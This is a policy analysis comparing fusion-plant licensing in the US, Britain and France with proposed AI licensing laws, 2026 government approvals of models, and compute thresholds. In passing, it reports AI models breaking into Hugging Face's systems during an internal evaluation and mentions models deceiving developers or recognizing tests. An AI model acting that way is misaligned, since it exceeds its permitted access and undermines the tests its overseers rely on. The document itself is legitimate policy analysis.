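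The amount of tritium expected at a commercial fusion plant has risen since the Commission voted. In November 2022 the NRC staff expected a plant to hold less than 100 grams. By February 2026, companies had told the agency to expect about 5 to 10 million curies, or roughly 500 to 1,000 grams at the NRC's conversion rate. That is at least five times the staff's earlier upper estimate. The agency still classifies these machines as near-term. It may be right, because the danger depends on how much tritium can escape. But if the Commission had adopted a 100-gram limit, the NRC would have had to publicly justify raising it.

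### The proposed rule of February 26, 2026

The proposal defines a fusion machine as one that can transform atomic nuclei through fusion and directly capture and use the products, such as heat or particles. This definition comes from the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that also classified the radioactive material from these machines as byproduct material. The definition doesn't specify a fuel or size, so it can cover both a machine that makes neutrons for industry and a large power station, although the requirements for each depend partly on how much radioactive material it holds.

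An application would have to include:

- a general description of the machine;
- a summary of the operating and emergency procedures that concern radiation, with diagrams of shielding, interlocks and monitors;
- the responsibilities and qualifications of the radiation safety staff;
- the training that personnel receive;
- a plan for inspecting and maintaining the machine;
- a method for keeping track of radioactive material.

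If a design doesn't fit the items on shielding, handling and controls, the applicant can instead explain how its own features keep it safe and answer questions NRC staff raised before it applied. To approve a license, the NRC must find that the applicant has shown adequate training and planning to operate and dismantle the machine. Some licensees must also set money aside for dismantling. These requirements are much shorter than those for a reactor's safety analysis report, but the NRC can demand more information from any applicant and attach conditions to any license.

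Fusion facilities would be subject to the NRC's ordinary radiation dose limits, which have long been 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. An applicant that holds more than a set amount of unsealed radioactive material (for tritium, 20,000 curies, or about two grams) must also calculate the largest dose an accidental release could give someone offsite. If that dose is more than 1 rem, the applicant needs an emergency plan for protecting the public. Otherwise, onsite procedures are enough.

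Existing rules require a licensee to report an attempted theft of more than 10 curies of tritium, about a milligram. It must also report a loss if more than 10 millicuries, about a microgram, is still missing 30 days after it learns of the loss. In a plant that holds 500 grams, a microgram is one part in 500 million. The plant would also make tritium, burn it and lose some into the walls. One state has already raised the reporting threshold for a licensee that couldn't account for such small amounts. The NRC has asked the public whether it should raise the federal thresholds, and would meanwhile let licensees estimate their total inventory by calculation.

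**Environmental review.** Applicants to the NRC would submit an environmental report unless an exemption for minor actions applied. The agency could then issue a short assessment if it expected no significant effects, and would prepare a full environmental impact statement only if circumstances called for one.

Fusion waste could go to existing sites for low-level radioactive waste. Those sites' classification tables date from the early 1980s and may not include some of the materials that fusion will produce. Before accepting materials missing from the tables, a site's operator would have to show that a person who accidentally dug into the waste would receive no more than 0.5 rem a year.

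### The states as licensing authorities

Most fusion developers will deal with a state agency instead of the NRC. Thirty-nine "Agreement States" have taken over the licensing and inspection of certain radioactive materials within their borders, and all of them except Wyoming would regulate fusion machines. Wyoming's agreement mainly covers uranium milling. Agreement States have regulated laboratory-scale fusion for over 25 years.

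The NRC would require the states' rules to be more closely compatible on some points than on others. States would have to adopt the definition of a fusion machine almost word for word. For most application requirements they would only have to meet the same essential objectives, and the federal environmental review would not bind them. A similar division could suit AI if several American states licensed developers. A shared definition of the licensed activity would stop a company from being covered in one state and exempt in the next, while states could still require different evidence.

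Tennessee adopted its own fusion regulations before the federal rule was final. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) reports that they were the first in any state and took effect on June 9, 2026. On August 31 the state announced a license for Type One Energy, which plans to build a prototype and then a 400-megawatt power plant on the site of a former coal plant. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026) reports that the company can now break ground on the first phase and expects the power plant to be fully running by 2034.

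The federal rule was still a proposal at that point. Public comments closed on May 27, and the NRC planned to complete the rule by December 2027, just in time to meet Congress's deadline.

### Are the rules too light?

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, supports the byproduct material approach as proportionate for near-term machines, but its paper *The Fusion Framework* identifies several problems. Fixed tritium thresholds suit fuel that stays in a container better than fuel that constantly circulates. The NRC is settling how to dispose of fusion waste before it finishes revising its general waste rules. The proposal contains little on safeguards against weapons use, although neutrons from a fusion machine could in principle turn uranium into plutonium. The institute would also require at least a simple emergency plan for doses below 1 rem, as a proposed rule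 for fission reactors does.

After the 2023 vote, the institute argued in *The NRC Picks a Regulatory Pathway for Fusion* that the industry would eventually need its own framework. It thought nobody could realistically write one by 2027 because the designs were so uncertain.

The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made the most detailed argument for stricter rules in a letter titled *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022). The committee accepted the lighter license for small machines, but only those with less than 10 grams of tritium in active use and neutron damage that knocks at most about one in ten atoms out of place in the surrounding material. It proposed regulating larger machines under the hybrid approach.

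The committee thought that the staff had underestimated the hazards of full-scale plants. It calculated that a plant producing one gigawatt of heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, or about 150 grams a day, and would therefore have roughly a kilogram in active use. The heat remaining after shutdown in the parts nearest the plasma could be as intense per cubic meter as in a conventional reactor. The magnets could store 10 to 100 gigajoules, and a fault could release enough of it to melt nearby barriers.

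The committee estimated that even the worst accident would have to release less than about 50 grams of tritium to avoid any need for evacuation. A plant with 500 grams could meet this limit if no accident could release more than a tenth of its supply, for example because the operator kept the tritium in several separate systems. The companies' newer inventory figures are closer to the committee's estimate than to the staff's, which strengthens the committee's case for a numerical criterion. The heat comparison is weaker evidence, because similar heat per cubic meter in a thin layer doesn't mean the whole plant has as much heat to remove as a fission core.

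The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, objects to the category itself. In *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors* (2024), it argues that the Commission gave in to industry pressure and chose to regulate the radioactive materials but not the safety of the machines' operation. It adds that two NRC staff members filed an alternative view with the draft rule. The criticism is partly fair, because applicants would not have to analyze possible accidents individually as reactor applicants do. They would, however, have to describe their emergency procedures and maintenance, and many would have to calculate an accident dose.

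### Britain and France

Britain went further than the United States and put its choice into an act of Parliament. The Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion energy facilities from the nuclear site license that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive's radiation rules still apply and, in England, the Environment Agency issues permits for radioactive materials and waste. Both agencies had already overseen the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment near Oxford that used tritium and ran until 2023. A statute gives developers more certainty than a regulator's decision, but reversing it would normally require another act.

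France applies its nuclear installation rules to ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in the south of the country. These rules cover, among others, sites that hold more than set amounts of radioactive material. ITER expects to have up to 4 kilograms of tritium, several times what American companies have told the NRC to expect. The government authorized the installation by decree in 2012, after a safety review. ITER is an international organization with legal immunities, but its founding treaty requires it to observe French nuclear safety law.

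The French regulator also set a hold point before ITER could weld together the first sections of its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma. In January 2022 it declined to lift the hold. It wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect workers and that the foundations could carry the added weight. It was also concerned that the edges of some sections did not align. Welding would have made these problems much harder to correct. Later that year ITER found cracks in cooling pipes that needed extensive repairs, so the regulator was only one cause of the project's delays.

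| | United States | Britain | France (ITER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | User and producer of byproduct material | Fusion energy facility, exempt from a nuclear site license | Nuclear installation |
| Main authority | State agency in 38 states, NRC elsewhere | Health and Safety Executive and environmental regulators | National nuclear safety authority |
| What decides the category | The use of fusion | The use of fusion | Amount of radioactive material |
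| Who can change the category | The Commission or Congress | Parliament | The government |

### Applying this to AI

American and British laws do not treat fusion as fission merely because both are nuclear, but they still classify a machine by the process it uses. France's approach is closer to licensing by hazard. The American rules also consider radiation dose, which partly makes up for classifying by process. A rem measures the risk to a human body whatever the source, so a regulator can compare a hospital's radioactive source with a fusion plant. Engineers can estimate how much material an accident would release, how far it would spread and what dose a neighbor would receive. If the dose is too high, they know what to change, such as the amount of tritium in each tank.

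AI has no agreed measure of this kind. Training compute is closer to the size of a machine than to a dose, and no accepted formula converts it into expected harm. A list like Wright's might work better. A developer could qualify for a lighter license if, for example, its models had no live internet access during training, it could quickly stop every running copy, and tests showed that the models gave little help with biological weapons. Inspectors could check the first two directly, but the third would depend on tests that a model might recognize, so it should count for less. Even the first two would be less secure than fusion's characteristics, which follow from the physics of a plasma, because an employee can change a network setting in minutes.

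Settling the regulatory category early helped fusion companies design their machines and raise money with some idea of the rules. It is too late to do this for frontier models in general, because several companies already sell them, and a licensing law would need a transition period for existing developers. It may still be possible for facilities where AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Deciding early is risky because the regulator has to rely on developers' forecasts. The forecast for tritium rose at least fivefold in little more than three years, and forecasts about AI are likely to be less reliable.

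An AI law should therefore specify who can ask for the category to be reviewed and how quickly the regulator must respond. If the NRC meets the 2027 deadline, it will have taken nearly five years to get from its options paper to a final fusion rule. This is tolerable for power plants due in the 2030s, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time. The law could let the regulator's staff, outside evaluators and other agencies request a review, and require a published answer within a few weeks. In the meantime, the regulator would need the power to add license conditions immediately, as the NRC already can. Hold points would also help, because they let a regulator stop a project before an irreversible step without reclassifying it, as the French regulator could with ITER. An AI regulator with this power would depend less on lawmakers having chosen the right category.

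## How close is AI development to being licensed now?

No American or European law requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model. But in 2026 the U.S. government decided when the public could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without Congress ever having given it a licensing power. Members of Congress and California legislators have since proposed bills that would create different kinds of legal controls, some of which cover development as well as release.

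### Laws already passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called it the first of its kind because its duties fall on the companies that develop models instead of the businesses that use them. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely, and the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

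Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But no official decides whether a framework is good enough, so a company can publish a weak one, follow it and stay within the law.

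The duty to report incidents is also narrow. SB 53 generally counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without physically hurting anyone. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether this attack, or any other incident of the past year, met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

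New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would override parts of all three state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting as the functions the bill would take over from the states. It doesn't list licensing, because no state requires a license to develop AI.

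The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training compute exceeds a set amount. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of knowing that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission may learn about a model during training, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before continuing.

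Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The power to issue such orders resembles the power to revoke a license, although the company never needed one. The duties depend on a model entering the European market, so the Act has much less effect on a model a company keeps for its own use.

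China comes closer to licensing releases. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The rules exempt research and internal use. Officials pay close attention to the services' political content.

On Britain's scale for regulating radiation work, the American state laws are closest to notification, and the European law is closest to registration with strong inspection powers. None of them reaches consent.

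### The American approvals of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state AI safety laws. Its position changed quickly after Mythos.

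On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. The order states that it must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both.

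Export rules restrict which foreign people and companies may receive a technology, and can cover foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that serves millions of customers online can't easily check their nationality, which is probably why a rule about exports cut off Americans too. The interruption was temporary, and by November a newer version, Fable 5.2, was generally available from Anthropic.

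Next, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. The process took twelve days, far less than the review of a drug or a reactor takes, but the public never learned what officials had examined.

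In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained.

That autumn the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors who stay after a launch could see much more of a company than officials who review one model. But Congress hasn't passed a law requiring developers to hire auditors, and a bad audit report wouldn't by itself make anything illegal.

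### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together let it set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have it. The center accepts that no single step created a license. It regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and thinks OpenAI agreed to the government's request with that example in mind.

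OpenAI did not legally need a license to release GPT-5.6 on June 26, because no published rule prohibited the release. But the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market, and OpenAI had more models to release. As Carpenter and Ezell observed of drug companies, a firm in that position has good reason to keep the regulator's favor. Hashim and colleagues, who want stricter federal law, likewise write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the government already does.

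The label therefore fits releases reasonably well, but not development, since public accounts give no sign that the government stopped either company from training models or using them internally. The same month GPT-5.6 received clearance, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a system that only controls launches would not have prevented.

The center mainly objects to the secrecy. A developer can't prepare for a test whose criteria it doesn't know, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rivals alike. The center imagines the administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened, but it points to the administration's record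 of retaliation, including the Defense Department's court fight since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

A defender of the administration could reply that officials needed discretion to act quickly. Mythos appeared in April, and proposing a rule, collecting comments and publishing a final version can easily take a year. The NRC expects to need nearly five years for its fusion rule. Meanwhile, hackers could have used the model against hospitals or power companies. Publishing detailed criteria would also help attackers decide which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well on known tests. The center itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

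This reply is a good defense of what the government did in June but less convincing for August. By then officials had a finished framework. They could have published the procedure, the kinds of risk they consider and a deadline for decisions while keeping the test questions secret, roughly as driving examiners do.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets out a fast and open procedure for restricting models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on a preliminary finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, without advance notice if there is no time to give it. The order would have to state its basis, what it restricts and what the developer must do to have it lifted, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would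 have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would probably rule out using export controls as the Commerce Department did in June, at least where the stated reason was imminent catastrophe.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from cybersecurity to AI education, and would have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Bullock thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but considered it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

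The FRONTIER Act is its narrower successor. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
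- Large developers also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent audit every year.
- Very large developers also hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government license, which can see unredacted records at any time.

A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who then considers an emergency order. The bill licenses these organizations but not the companies they inspect. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", which seems right because a developer has to disclose a lot but doesn't need anyone's approval until an emergency arises.

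Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals because it contains no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require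 all AI companies to have them.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three, though Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published it on December 2 as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. A model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight.

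Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three with support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The proposal's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would begin only after 18 months. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to clearance in less than two weeks, and OpenAI had launched its successor, GPT-6 Astra, by early September. Several more generations could appear before the first routine test under the act.

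A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on September 23 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, instead of licensing it, and would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, officials wouldn't have to decide when a superintelligent model is safe enough to release, but they would still have to recognize one, preferably before a company had finished building it. They would need much the same tests and inspectors for this as a licensing authority.

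### California's December bills

California legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7, the first day of their new session. One of them, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would rewrite SB 53 to cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

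AB 1 would also close the gap in incident reporting. It would expand the definition of a critical incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026, and would give companies 24 hours to report one, or one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The bill still would not require a license. A developer would have to assess its model before using it, but would not have to wait for the state to accept the assessment. The state would need only the power to reject an assessment to turn this step into a hold point.

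State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, deals with the pace of development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of both bills, lists SB 27's main tools as a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on AI research, a minimum share for safety and security, and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The bill would also let the state limit how quickly models improve. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 because AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves, but a year earlier was too worried that a government would apply such a law badly to support one. At least one OpenAI employee has doubts about the cap on computing power.

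SB 27 resembles a fishing quota more than a reactor license. The state would limit total computing power rather than examine each training run. This could suit a regulator that doesn't understand the models well, since computing power is easier to measure than danger. But a company could stay within its quota and still train a dangerous model.

Two more bills, SB 11 and SB 13, appeared on the same day. Mowshowitz says SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for shutting down unsafe systems.

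### How the proposals compare

The last column shows whether each proposal governs development, release or both. Development here includes a company's internal use of its own models.

| Proposal | Covers | What needs approval | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status and start date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers of advanced models | Release | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Release only |
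| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier developers | No separate permit, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | Draft of December 2, 2026; emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Development and release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Frontier developers in three tiers | Nothing | Auditors for large developers, plus verification organizations for the largest | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | Introduced July 23, 2026; main regulations due within 180 days | Both, but restricts them only in an emergency |
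| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Frontier developers | Nothing routinely | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Public by early December 2026 | Approval at neither stage |
| Sanders bill | Anyone building superintelligence | Nothing, because it bans superintelligence | New Department of AI would police the industry | New Department of AI | Unveiled September 23, 2026 | Development |
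| AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan) | Frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest | Nothing, but the developer must assess risks first | The developer, with state-assigned evaluators inside the largest | OES, by emergency order | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Development and release |
| SB 27 (Becker) | Frontier developers | Nothing case by case; the state sets limits | Developers report to the state | The state, by tightening the limits | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Development |

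None of the seven appears to require a permit before an ordinary training run. MONITOR has the clearest approval requirement, but it applies after the weights exist. SAFE applies earlier, before a company's own staff use the model, so it comes closest to the separate hold point for internal deployment that seems necessary given OpenAI's incidents. A regime that combined SAFE's government testers with MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would be stronger than either alone.

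The FRONTIER Act is the weakest in ordinary times, but it may be the most useful template for emergencies because it details how the government must justify an order and when the order ends. Any licensing law would need similar rules for models already in use.

### What could become law, and when

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire. Schiff introduced MONITOR with one month left, so the bill is best understood as a first draft for 2027.

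Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help MONITOR and Trahan's version of FRONTIER. President Trump could veto either. The executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but the administration has since acted as though it wants some control over releases, so its response is hard to predict. It might welcome a statute that confirms this control but resist one that requires it to publish its reasons.

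California could act sooner. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature starts work in earnest on January 4, 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta's department is formally sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, and the speaker of the Assembly is a coauthor of AB 1. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form. Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor would decide whether to sign it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, though legislators can make one effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

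Congress could also override California's rules. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, the Great American AI Act, if adopted as drafted, could conflict with the state's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. The three main federal proposals of December would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If Congress keeps that approach, a developer in San Francisco could need federal approval to release a model and also face California limits on how fast it builds the next one.

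## Where should a fixed threshold be set, and how long does it last?

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act applies its extra duties from 10^25, a tenth as much, and AB 1 would lower California's threshold to the same level. Regulators like fixed thresholds because they are easy to check, hard to dispute and known in advance, so a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will cover a model.

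### Fixed thresholds for chemical sites

The EU has used fixed thresholds for chemical sites since 1982. The rules take their name from Seveso, an Italian town that a cloud of dioxin from a chemical plant contaminated in 1976. The current directive, from 2012, lists quantities for each substance, including these:

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
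| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied flammable gases | 50 | 200 |

A site that reaches the lower quantity must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper quantity it also needs a safety report and an emergency plan, and inspectors normally visit every year instead of every three. An operator can't avoid the rules by holding a little of several poisons, because it has to divide the amount of each by the listed quantity and add the results. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both lower quantities, but

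6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1,

and a total of 1 or more puts it in the lower tier.

Thresholds for quantities of hazardous chemicals can last for decades because a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1982. But the harm a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do depends on how well its developer used that compute.

### What AI laws measure

**Training compute.** Engineers can estimate a model's pre-training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight in use and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about

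6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is suited to regulation: large training runs are physically easy to spot, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. But Ansari also finds that no government has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Regulators accept those figures unverified, which is part of why the threshold is easy to check.

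Nobody derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence about danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find no research showing that models above it are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

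The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission lacks the staff to evaluate every general-purpose model.

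SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants already measure revenue, and the test spares small companies. However, a company can build powerful models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 without a product on the market. A revenue test is therefore weakest for companies that keep their models for internal use.

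A test based on research spending would cover a company like this. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

**Tested capability.** A law could apply when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Capability is closer than compute or money to what legislators care about. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on who uses a model and how. Estimating the risk directly is harder. The paper says that for rare catastrophes, the estimates tend to span a very broad range and give no clear threshold.

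Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability trigger would reward developers for not testing for dangerous abilities, since they wouldn't have to report what they hadn't found. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, so tests are better suited to deciding what a licensee may do than to deciding who needs a license.

### How a compute threshold decays

Suppose that a model needs C FLOP of training to acquire some ability today, and that better methods divide the requirement by r every year. After t years it needs

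C / r^t

and the requirement falls tenfold every 1/log₁₀(r) years. If r is 3, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs 10^25 after about 2.1 years. A developer could then build an equally capable model at a tenth of California's threshold.

Threefold a year was long the usual estimate, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, still used it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026 by a group that tracks AI trends, makes a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, goes higher still. These rates give very different lifetimes for a threshold:

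| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× (older estimate) | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× (best guess) | 1 year | 1 × 10^24 |
| 50× (high end) | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |
| 60× (highest estimate) | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AB 1 would normally follow two years later. At the older rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls ninefold in that time, so AB 1's tenfold cut would be just enough to keep up. At Epoch AI's best-guess rate, it falls a hundredfold, so the new threshold would be ten times too high on the day it took effect. The same decline would weaken SB 27's exemption for small models.

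All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies seldom publish their training compute and almost never say how much went into post-training. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from companies' larger training runs, and a developer that kept its runs small would gain less.

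Newer data suggest faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well OpenAI's models predict unseen samples of the company's own code after pre-training. A standard measure of the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this, but an efficiency rate estimated from older models could easily be too low.

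Requiring a license for large training runs would do little to slow the decay of a fixed threshold. Barnett cataloged 36 efficiency improvements used in two leading open models and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed even if nobody could use more than eight high-end chips. The true compute totals were larger, since Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, but much of the research that makes a threshold obsolete still uses far less compute than the threshold.

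### What training compute leaves out

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's training would miss most of the compute behind it. A regulator with authority over the large model's developer could limit who may use its outputs for distillation, although a rival can also collect them through an ordinary customer account.

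Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can make it much more capable with little extra compute. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's review, a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, but these may be a tiny fraction of the total. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

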